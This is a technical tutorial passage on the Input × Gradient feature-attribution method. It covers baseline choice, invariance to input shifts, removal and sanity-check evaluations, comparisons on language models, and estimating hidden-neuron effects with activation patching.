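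*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, that predicts how far the disease will have progressed after a year. The standard copy of this dataset has the mean already subtracted from every feature. Body mass index has the largest coefficient, 399, yet a patient with an average body mass index gets an Input × Gradient score of zero for it. The model's constant term, 154.15, is close to the average progression in the data, so the scores explain how a patient's prediction differs from that of the average patient. If body mass index were in its usual units, every patient would get a positive score for it, because the index is always above zero.

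Higgs and colleagues consider the low scores near the mean appropriate for weather and climate models, because near-average conditions give a model little to predict from. They point out that the Lorenz-63 system never visits zero in its raw coordinates. Standardising moves zero to the mean state, which is easier to interpret but may not be physically possible either.

### A brighter or fainter input

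Dimming a photograph rescales the input without changing the network. When the input in the running example is scaled by 0.2, the first hidden neuron's total becomes 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, and the neuron switches off. Only h_2 = 0.4 remains active, and increasing x_2 lowers h_2, so the score of x_2 changes sign, from 1 to −0.2.

The new scores are accurate. In the faint input, x_2 lowers the output because the path through which it raised the output is inactive. A method that gave both inputs the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them.

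Making the input brighter has a milder effect here. At (6, 2), both hidden neurons stay on, and the scores are 18 and 2, in the same proportion as 9 and 1. A bias matters less as the inputs grow, so in a ReLU network the set of active neurons eventually stops changing. Without biases, the proportions would stay the same at any brightness, which is why Hesse and colleagues' bias-free networks gave the same heatmap pattern for faded photographs. With a sigmoid output, scores can approach zero as the input grows, and a model that normalises its embeddings hardly responds to their scale.

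Rescaling the input alone is easy to confuse with a change of units, which also adjusts the weights to keep the output the same. Passing pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network trained on values from 0 to 1, without adjusting the weights, makes the image 255 times brighter. Comparing the outputs before looking at the scores catches this mistake, because a changed output means the network is no longer processing the same case.

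### Crossing a ReLU's threshold

A tiny change to the input can change the scores a lot if it switches a neuron on. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x − 10).

| x | Output | Gradient | Input × Gradient | Integrated Gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 5 |

From the first row to the second, the output rises by 0.01 and the score by 10.01. The bias contributes the remaining −10, which a heatmap of the scores leaves out. The Integrated Gradients score rises smoothly because nearly all of the integration path lies below the threshold. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same values as Integrated Gradients here.

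The size of the jump is the change in the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline. If we shifted the encoding so that zero stood for the old value of 10, the score at 10.01 would be 0.01·1 = 0.01, with no noticeable jump. The jump is therefore mainly a problem at thresholds far from the baseline.

The running example has such a threshold at a quarter of the original input, (0.75, 0.25), where the first hidden neuron switches on. The output is about 0.5 just below and just above it, but the scores jump from 0.75 and −0.25 to 2.25 and 0.25.

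Smooth activation functions replace the jump with a steep rise. With softplus in place of the ReLU, the score grows from about 1 at x = 8 to 10.6 at x = 12, while the output grows from 0.13 to 2.13. With either kind of activation, two nearly identical inputs can get quite different explanations. Adding a little noise to the input and recomputing the scores shows whether a particular explanation has this problem.

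### Two networks with the same predictions and different heatmaps

The best-known criticism of Input × Gradient on these grounds concerns shifting the input. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. The two networks gave the same output for every image, and both classified 98.3% of the images correctly.

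The plain gradients of the two networks were identical, but their Input × Gradient heatmaps differed. The algebra above shows how. In the first encoding, the black background pixels have the value 0, so their scores are 0. In the second, the white pixels of the digit have the value 0 and the background pixels have the value −1. The scores therefore move from the digit to its background, although both networks classify the images in the same way.

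Kindermans and colleagues propose that an explanation should not change when the input is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model, a requirement they call input invariance. Averaging the scores over many noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) did not help meet this requirement, because every copy contains the same shift.

They also showed that someone could use a shift to produce a chosen explanation. To give an image x the scores s, it is enough to add

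m_i = s_i / (∂f/∂x_i) − x_i

to each pixel and adjust the biases. The pixel's new value is s_i divided by its gradient, so multiplying by the gradient gives s_i. In the running example, suppose someone wants scores of 1 and 9 instead of 9 and 1. They need to add 1/3 − 3 = −2.67 to x_1 and 9/1 − 1 = 8 to x_2. The input becomes (0.33, 9), the output is still 8, and the ranking of the features is reversed.

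Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target, and the cat appeared in the heatmap for a digit. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 per pixel because otherwise the heatmap would have shown only the cat and not the digit. This trick can produce any pattern among pixels with nonzero gradients, but it can't give a score to a pixel that the network ignores, because the gradient there is zero.

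Integrated Gradients also showed the cat, both with an all-zero baseline and with a uniform black one. PatternAttribution did not, because it computes its reference from the covariance of the data. Covariance measures how values vary together around their means, so adding a constant to every image doesn't change it.

### Has the explanation changed, or the question?

One reply is that these heatmaps should differ because they compare the digit with different baselines. If the encoding shifts but the baseline stays at zero, the baseline represents a different image. Input × Gradient compares the digit with a black image when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and with a white image when they run from −1 to 0.

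An older axiom, affine scale invariance, supports this reply. Sundararajan and Najmi's version requires the scores to stay the same when the input and baseline undergo the same change of units and zero point, as in their example of Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model is adjusted to match. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) distinguishes this from scale invariance, which covers only changes of units. Input × Gradient satisfies scale invariance but not the affine version, because its baseline stays at zero.

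The remedy is to make the baseline explicit. If x′ is the baseline, the score becomes

(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

If the input and baseline are both changed from x_i to c·x_i + d, and the model is adjusted to give the same outputs, the scores stay the same. The difference between input and baseline is multiplied by c, the gradient is divided by c, and d cancels. For the ice cream model with a baseline of 15 °C (59 °F), the score on a 20 °C (68 °F) day is (20 − 15)·2 = 10 in Celsius and (68 − 59)·1.11 ≈ 10 in Fahrenheit.

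| Score | After a change of units | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Unchanged |
| Input × Gradient | Unchanged | Changes |
| (x − x′) × gradient, with x′ converted too | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, tested this reply by repeating the shift experiment. Kindermans and colleagues had found that Integrated Gradients passed their test with a black baseline but failed with an all-zero one. Tan considers the comparison unfair because only the black baseline shifts with the data. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, Integrated Gradients produced the original explanation again.

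It did not return when Tan shifted a cross-shaped group of pixels and left the others alone. Tan argues that such a shift distorts the information the model receives. The algebra doesn't support that explanation, because x_i − x′_i stays the same even if m_i varies from pixel to pixel, as long as the first layer can absorb the shift. A fully connected layer can, but a convolutional layer generally can't, because each of its filters uses one bias for the whole image. A filter that adds two neighbouring pixels would need a different correction inside the cross, along its edge and outside it. If the layer pads the image with zeros, it can't absorb even a uniform shift at the borders unless the padding is shifted too. This may or may not be what happened in Tan's experiment, but it is worth checking the outputs before blaming the attribution method.

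The reply is right about the mathematics, but it leaves much of the criticism unanswered. A plain Input × Gradient heatmap doesn't show which baseline is being used, and the person who chose the encoding, which sets that baseline, was probably thinking about training rather than explanation. In the cat experiment, the implicit baseline is an image made from the negative of the shift, containing traces of the cat and the digit. The scores correctly estimate the difference from that image, but that comparison isn't useful. Moving the baseline along with the data also doesn't tell us which baseline to choose.

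Kindermans and colleagues mention normalising the data as a partial solution. If every image contains the same unwanted shift, the mean image contains it too, so subtracting the mean removes it, even if the shift is shaped like a cat. They caution that this won't work for every kind of transformation.

### Choosing what zero should mean

A user of Input × Gradient should therefore find out what zero means in the network's input and decide whether comparing against it makes sense. Ancona and colleagues describe zero as the usual choice and a reasonable one, because many networks output values near zero when given a zero input, but they also call it arbitrary. A real feature can also have the value zero, even though zero is used to represent a missing feature.

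The scores for a yes-or-no feature depend on how it is coded, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose smoking adds 2 to a linear model's risk score. With smokers coded as 1 and non-smokers as 0, a smoker gets a score of 2 and a non-smoker gets 0. If the codes are swapped and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions the same, the smoker gets 0 and the non-smoker gets −2. With codes of 1 and −1, the scores are 1 and −1. The smoker's score is 2 higher than the non-smoker's in each case, but someone who reads only the non-smoker's explanation could conclude that smoking status was irrelevant or that it mattered a great deal, depending on the coding.

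For images, a black baseline is useful because it is a valid input that contains no objects. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of random noise also contains none, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. However, with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to a black dog or if the network relies on an area being empty.

Ancona and colleagues encoded their digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so a baseline of zero is mid-grey. In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of a handwritten 0. The empty space is plausible evidence for a 0, because a stroke there would suggest another digit. With a black baseline, those pixels would have scored zero. A black baseline is better for finding which strokes mattered, while a grey one also allows empty space to receive a score.

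For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a word with no importance, even though no real word has it. Another option is the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts to a fixed length. If e is a token's embedding and p is the padding embedding, the token's score is the dot product of e − p with the gradient. However, many models mask padding during attention, so training may never have made its embedding neutral.

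Zero is a riskier baseline when the inputs are the output of another network. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers that detect tumours in microscope slides from embeddings of tissue patches. A zero vector may have an unintended meaning in the embedding space, and the dataset average tends to favour the most common class. The method therefore compares patches from tumour slides with patches from slides without tumours.

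For forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest comparing against the usual conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another member of the ensemble (one of several forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions). Each gives a different but sensible comparison.

One can also choose a baseline by looking at the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. They add that this isn't enough, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope to make its "elephant" score zero, and the picture would still contain a lot of other information. Tan searches for the input at which the model's class probabilities are as equal as possible. On small artificial datasets where the relevant features were known, Integrated Gradients was most accurate with baselines near that point.

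On MNIST, Tan found that the best baseline was near zero for some networks but not for others, including one made by shifting the inputs and biases of an earlier network. This evidence is weaker, since Tan judged the baselines by their agreement with a combination of existing explanation methods. A classifier can also be undecided about an input that isn't empty, such as an image that looks half like a 3 and half like an 8.

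Using several baselines is simpler with this method than with Integrated Gradients. The gradient in (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i doesn't depend on the baseline, so averaging the scores over a thousand baselines gives the same result as using the mean baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the mean and random training examples as separate choices of reference. They are separate for Integrated Gradients, where each baseline has its own path, but here averaging the scores over the examples is equivalent to using their mean.

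The choice of baseline also affects how methods perform in tests. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small models with known correct scores, normally uses a baseline of zero because people typically consider zero neutral. A method with another baseline could fail such a test even if its scores are correct for that baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines tests that remove the highest-scoring features from a linear model. It proves that Input × Gradient is among the best possible methods if removal means setting a feature to zero, but that other methods are best if it means replacing the feature with uniform noise.

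### Trying a second baseline

The best protection against an arbitrary zero is to repeat the calculation under a second reasonable encoding. Changing the encoding amounts to changing the baseline x′, so the user can subtract the new baseline and reuse the gradient, without a new network or backward pass. The table shows this calculation for the running example.

| Baseline | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Sum of scores | True difference in output |
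|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Which feature matters more here depends on the baseline. Relative to zero or (1, 1), x_1 contributed more than x_2, but relative to (3, 0), only x_2 contributed. If two sensible baselines give different rankings, the user should report both results or explain why one baseline suits the question. The last two columns show how well the gradient describes the model between each baseline and the input, and computing them takes one extra forward pass per baseline.

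Including the preprocessing in the model and taking the gradient with respect to the original pixels or measurements helps prevent accidental shifts. The baseline is then zero in the original units, which is black for pixels, however the network encodes its input. Anyone who wants another baseline can subtract it in units that readers understand.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that publish attribution scores, and argue that authors should state the assumptions behind any heatmap they publish. For Input × Gradient, one sentence can state the encoding and the baseline, such as "pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the baseline is a black image".

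## Testing the ranking by removing parts of the input

Once the baseline is explicit, researchers can test a feature's score by setting the feature to its baseline value, rerunning the network and comparing the drop in output with the score. They call this ablation, or occlusion when they cover part of an image.

In the running example, h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and f = 2·h_1 + h_2. The input is (3, 1) and the output is 8.

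| Set to zero | New input | New output | Fall in output | Fall predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| x_2 | (3, 0) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The ranking is right, and the score of x_2 is exact. The score of x_1 is 1 too high because h_2 switches off once x_1 drops below 1. Below that point, the output falls by 2 instead of 3 for each unit removed from x_1, so the total fall is 2·3 + 1·2 = 8.

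### Removing features in order of score

An image has too many pixels for a table like this, so people usually remove features cumulatively, starting with the highest score:

```
order = features sorted by score, highest first
z = copy of x
for i in order:
    z[i] = baseline[i]
    record f(x) - f(z)
```

If the ranking is good, the output falls early. But removing enough of any input eventually ruins the output, so the curve means little by itself. Running the same loop with several random orders shows how much the output would have fallen without the ranking.

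One variant removes the lowest-scoring features first, which should leave the output steady, or raise it if those features have negative scores. Another, the insertion test, starts from an empty input and adds the features back. In work on text, comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top-scoring tokens, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those tokens. A faithful ranking therefore has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

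Which ranking does better can depend on how many features are removed. Ancona and colleagues ranked the pixels in the handwritten 0 mentioned earlier using Integrated Gradients, which gave high ranks to the empty middle, and Occlusion-1, which zeroes each pixel by itself. Removing pixels in the Occlusion-1 order lowered the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, and after that the Integrated Gradients order did. A plausible reason is that the middle pixels have a large effect only when many are removed together.

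### The Sensitivity-n test

Removing features in order tests only the ranking. Ancona and colleagues also wanted to test the sizes of the scores, on groups of features of every size. They say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group S of n features,

Σ_{i in S} score_i = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero).

For n = 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone. Occlusion-1 satisfies this by definition. When n is the total number of features, the condition is completeness with a zero baseline, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

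Checking every group is impossible, so they drew 100 random groups of each size they tested, from a single feature up to about 80% of the features. For each group, they added up the scores and measured how much the output fell when they removed the group. They then computed the correlation between the sums and the falls in output across the 100 groups, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs. Correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all twice as large as they should be can still have a correlation of 1.

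Their models were small by current standards. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST digits, with four activation functions, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. They also used Inception V3, a large image classifier from 2015, and two networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. They removed pixels by setting them to mid-grey and words by zeroing their whole embeddings.

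On some of the small networks, Input × Gradient closely tracked the effect of removing single features. On the fully connected digit network with tanh activations, it matched Occlusion-1 more closely than any other gradient-based method. A close match requires the gradient at the input to be near its average as the feature goes to zero, so the output can't curve much over that range.

One of the review classifiers had a single hidden layer and was nearly linear, so each word contributed almost independently of the others. All the methods agreed on this classifier, and the correlation was close to 1 for almost every group size. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong, which left false positive and negative scores scattered across their heatmaps. The sign of a single pixel's score is therefore weak evidence when Input × Gradient is applied to a deep image network.

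Occlusion-1 was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation with the change in output dropped steadily as larger groups of features were removed. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for measuring the joint effect of many features, but DeepLIFT's Rescale rule failed on the LSTM, which multiplies activations together.

### Why no list of scores predicts every removal

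No method in the comparison did well at every group size. This is because Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal the fall in the output from removing that feature alone, so a method can also satisfy Sensitivity-2 only if removing any pair of features lowers the output by the sum of their separate falls.

No method can meet this requirement in the running example. Removing x_1 lowers the output by 8 and removing x_2 lowers it by 1, so the scores would have to be 8 and 1, which add up to 9. But removing both lowers the output by only 8, so the scores would also have to add up to 8.

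Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Their argument actually rules out interactions between features, but the function x_1² + x_2² is nonlinear and has none. At (3, 2), removing x_1 lowers this function by 9, removing x_2 lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 13, so scores of 9 and 4 predict the effect of every removal. Input × Gradient gives scores of 18 and 8 because the function is nonlinear.

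An input with 20 features has 20 scores, but there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 ways to remove one or more features. Unless the effects of removing individual features add up, the scores don't determine the effects of most of these removals. A method that does poorly when features are removed in groups of one size may still be useful for groups of another size.

### Weaknesses of removal tests

Interactions also make removal tests hard to interpret. With a redundant pair like the one described earlier, a high score for either feature fails the test.

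A second problem is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. When half the words of a review are missing, the output may change because the text lacks important words or because the model responds erratically to broken sentences. This problem affects models trained on photographs or sentences, but not Hao's hand-built networks, which accept any string of letters from their alphabet.

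*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how misleading the raw fall can be. In one part of the paper, they removed supposedly important steps from the written reasoning of large language models. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answering common-sense questions, this gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which looks excellent. But the chosen steps beat only 19% of random selections of the same size, so almost any removal would have ruined the answer.

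The replacement value also affects the result, even on a linear model, as the previous section noted. Blurring a patch keeps a photograph more natural than covering it with a grey square, but leaves some of the patch's information in place.

One solution is to train the model to handle missing input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Its mask stands for "no information at this position", and because it was trained on many texts with gaps, hiding a token produces a familiar kind of input. This approach doesn't help with models already trained only to predict the next token, and it doesn't remove interactions between parts of the input.

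Scores can also be tested without removing any of the input. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a grid and give each its own classifier output, with no connection to the other three. Any nonzero score on a disconnected photograph must be wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the output depends on it. Input × Gradient can't fail this test, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so passing it doesn't show how well the method ranks the connected pixels.

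### Scrambling the weights

A different kind of test changes the network and checks whether the scores change with it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, block by block from the output to the input. This gradually erased everything the network had learned, so an explanation of what it had learned should have disappeared too.

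The plain gradient maps changed, but Input × Gradient maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several blocks had random weights. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the rankings were similar before and after the weights were randomized. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input explains both results. Take three pixels with values 0, 0.1 and 1. If the trained network has gradients of 4, −2 and 1, the scores are 0, −0.2 and 1. If the scrambled network has gradients of −1, 3 and −2, the scores are 0, 0.3 and −2. Both nonzero scores change sign, but a heatmap of absolute scores is darkest at the first pixel and brightest at the third in both cases, because the pixel values increase in that order.

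Input × Gradient maps also showed the digit clearly for networks trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained these networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and on new digits the networks did no better than guessing. An analyst could easily have taken their maps for real explanations. An analyst also can't tell from the picture which class a map explains. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows Input × Gradient maps for various logits of a digit classifier, and the 3 in the input is visible in all of them.

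Later work accepts that an explanation should depend on the model, but disputes what a failed test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) attributes the failures of Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to the multiplication by the input. On this view, a map that changes little when the weights are randomized is no evidence that the gradient ignores them. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that the sign also matters, since Integrated Gradients fails the test with unsigned maps and passes it with signed ones.

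The result can also depend on the choice of task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, both passed the modified checks, even though guided backpropagation had been the clearest failure in the original experiments.

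Binder and colleagues add that a useless method can pass the test. Similarity is often measured with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look, which includes the covariance between the two maps. Two maps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so their similarity is almost as low as possible, which is a good result on this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods score better than they should.

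Scrambling also leaves some of the network's behavior intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of smooth grass, the patch stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of ResNet-34, which has residual connections, the new logits were still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed partly the same.

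Tests that remove parts of the input and tests that scramble the model's weights can rank methods in opposite orders. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat Input × Gradient, but guided backpropagation does badly in tests that scramble the weights.

The 2018 result is still a reason not to judge Input × Gradient heatmaps by eye. A network with random weights can also produce a sharp heatmap that outlines the object, so such a heatmap is no evidence that the network used the object. The result doesn't show that the signed scores are uninformative, and a removal test is a better way to check them.

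### Current language models

Most recent tests of input attribution use language models. The most detailed comparison that includes Input × Gradient is Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models judged movie reviews (IMDb and SST2), answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), answered questions about stories, and continued biographies.

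The main test removes tokens at random by setting their embeddings to zero. It rescales each token's score to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of keeping that token. An earlier version of this test had a serious flaw because it favored methods with higher average scores, which kept more of the text. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and Input × Gradient kept 19, and the random scores got the better result (0.132 against 0.086).

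Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. Squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, gives 0.81 and 0.01, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.41. They test shares from 5% to 95%. The keep test measures how close the output probabilities stay to the original when high-scoring tokens are kept, and the remove test measures how far the probabilities move when those tokens are removed.

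They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification tasks, removing or restoring 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted label differed from the original. The table gives averages for the Llama model. Higher is better in every results column except insertion.

| Method | Keep | Remove | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
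| Input × Gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.245 | 0.153 | 6.45 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.95 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.31 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.286 | 0.150 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.237 | 0.212 | 17.50 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.32 |
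| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.231 | 0.213 | – |

Value Zeroing is similar to occlusion because it zeroes one token's representation at a time. ReAGent replaces tokens with alternatives from a second language model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention inside the model.

Input × Gradient did at least as well as Integrated Gradients in all four tests and took a tenth of the time. This doesn't show that it is better in general, because Huang and Chan used 16 points to approximate the integral, which is few for a transformer, and Integrated Gradients did better more often than Input × Gradient in the 42 comparisons by Edin and colleagues described earlier.

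Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the deletion test on IMDb, Input × Gradient scored 0.193, barely above the 0.177 of random scores, while attention reached 0.257. On BoolQ, Input × Gradient scored higher than attention, 0.296 to 0.239. BoolQ also dominates the averages in the remove column, because its values are several times larger than those of the other tasks. Without it, Value Zeroing and attention would lead that column instead of Grad-ELLM. Input × Gradient's value of 2.2 on BoolQ means that removing its top tokens changed the output more than blanking the whole input did, which looks more like a reaction to strange inputs than a measure of importance.

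On the other two models, Input × Gradient was useful for finding tokens to keep but not for finding tokens to remove. With Mistral, it tied for the best average in the keep test, at 0.467 against 0.365 for random scores, but got 0.493 against 0.499 in the remove test. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it got 0.595 against 0.510 for random scores in the keep test, and 0.372 against 0.377 in the remove test. Attention beat it in both tests on that model. Even in the keep test on SST2, most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept.

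These figures are for the unmodified method. The comparison doesn't include the version that holds the normalisation divisor constant, which earlier sections showed can improve the token rankings a great deal. The main test also can't handle negative scores, because it treats each score as a probability.

Another newer method averages over every possible replacement for a token, so nobody has to choose a baseline. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be anything in the vocabulary, weighting each possible token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. On six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, this score was usually better than or close to Input × Gradient, occlusion, ReAGent and two other methods in four tests that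 replaced tokens instead of deleting them. The comparison used only seven prompts, too few to establish a ranking, and the score can take hours of GPU time to compute.

### How far the removal method changes the ranking

Changing one detail of the test can substantially change how the methods rank. Removing a token normally makes a transformer recompute its attention and rely more on the remaining tokens. Huang and Chan repeated their tests with the attention weights fixed at their original values. In the remove test on the smaller Llama model, Value Zeroing rose from eighth of nine methods to first, while Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh. Input × Gradient stayed near the top, with the third-best average.

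Basu and Chakraborty varied how they removed tokens from the input, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. A method's win rate is the percentage of 50 random selections that its own selection beats, so choosing tokens at random gives about 50%. They tested attention and a gradient method that they don't identify as Input × Gradient, so their results are more informative about removal tests than about Input × Gradient.

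For a small Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion, slightly above the gradient method's 83.7%. With replacement, the gradient method stayed at 83.4%, but attention dropped to 42.6%, which makes it look worse than guessing. On long movie reviews, the same model's attention win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. The difference between deletion and replacement was usually much smaller than in these examples, but in 5 of 28 cases it moved attention across the 55% line that the paper uses for positive evidence.

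With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Some were so close to 50% that chance could explain them. Others were clear failures. For example, in a short review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient method picked out the word "a".

For GPT-2 on the sentence task, the gradient method's win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% for three prompts that introduced the same question. The win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the chosen tokens matched the ones people had marked as important, so a selection still needs to be tested even if it looks plausible.

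Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing with at least two kinds of replacement and comparing the results with those for random selections of the same size. For Input × Gradient, one replacement should be zero, the baseline the scores assume, because the scores estimate the effect of zeroing parts of the input. If the ranking outperforms random selection only with zeros, the scores may still correctly estimate that effect, but they are weak evidence about which parts of the input the model needs.

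## Estimating a hidden neuron's effect from its activation and gradient

Removing parts of the input shows which parts affect the output, but not which neurons they act through. To find those neurons, researchers multiply a hidden neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The derivation is the same as for an input feature, so activation × gradient estimates how much the output would fall if we set the neuron to zero and reran the later layers.

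In the running example, f = 2·h_1 + h_2, and the input (3, 1) gives the activations h_1 = 3 and h_2 = 2. The gradients are 2 and 1, so the scores are 3·2 = 6 and 2·1 = 2.

| Set to zero | New output | Fall in output | Fall predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| h_2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 8 | 8 |

All three predictions are exact because the output is linear in the two hidden neurons. The scores also sum to the output, unlike the input scores of 9 and 1, because the bias of −1 is already part of h_1's activation.

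Another nonlinearity can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the network passed f through one more ReLU, g = ReLU(f − 5), which gives 8 − 5 = 3 on this input. That ReLU is active, so the scores are still 6 and 2. Setting h_2 to zero lowers g by 2, as predicted, but setting h_1 to zero lowers f to 2 and g to 0, a fall of 3 instead of the predicted 6. Most neurons in a deep network have many nonlinear layers after them, so their scores are approximations.

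### Comparing with another input instead of zero

Zero isn't always a useful comparison for a neuron. Someone who wants to know why a model answers "Spain" to one prompt and "China" to a nearly identical one needs to know which neurons make the difference. Activation patching tests this directly, by running the model on the second prompt, saving a neuron's activation, and inserting it while the model processes the first prompt. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in the output without the extra run:

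(h′ − h) · ∂f/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation on the original input and h′ is its activation on the contrasting input. When h′ = 0, this estimate equals activation × gradient with the sign reversed, because it estimates the change in the output, while activation × gradient estimates how much the output falls.

If the contrasting input in the running example is (3, 0), its hidden activations are 2 and 3 and its output is 7. The estimates are (2 − 3)·2 = −2 for h_1 and (3 − 2)·1 = 1 for h_2, which sum to the actual output difference of −1. Lowering x_2 from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the output by 2 through the first neuron and raises it by 1 through the second. Setting h_2 to zero lowers the output, but setting it to 3, its value at (3, 0), raises it.

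The estimate also depends on whether the calculation uses a neuron's value before or after its nonlinearity. On the input (−2, −2), the first neuron's total is −5 and its activation is 0. Using the totals gives an estimate of (−5 − 3)·2 = −16, while using the activations gives (0 − 3)·2 = −6, which is correct. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the activations for this reason. Using activations makes the gradient estimate more accurate, but the choice makes no difference to an actual intervention.

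### Adding scores within a layer and across layers

The hidden neurons' scores of 6 and 2 add up to the output of 8. The input scores of 9 and 1 and the bias's score of −2 also add up to 8. Adding the scores from both layers would give 16, twice the output, because the inputs affect the output through the hidden neurons.

If an input of 4 passes unchanged through neuron a and then neuron b to the output, both neurons score 4. Each score is correct, since zeroing either neuron lowers the output by 4. But the scores can't be added to get the effect of zeroing both neurons, because that also lowers the output by 4, not 8.

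The same applies to more elaborate methods such as conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that one can compute a neuron's conductance by moving from the baseline x′ to the input x in small steps, multiplying the neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation, and adding up the products. The conductances in any single hidden layer sum to f(x) − f(x′), so those in two layers sum to twice that difference.

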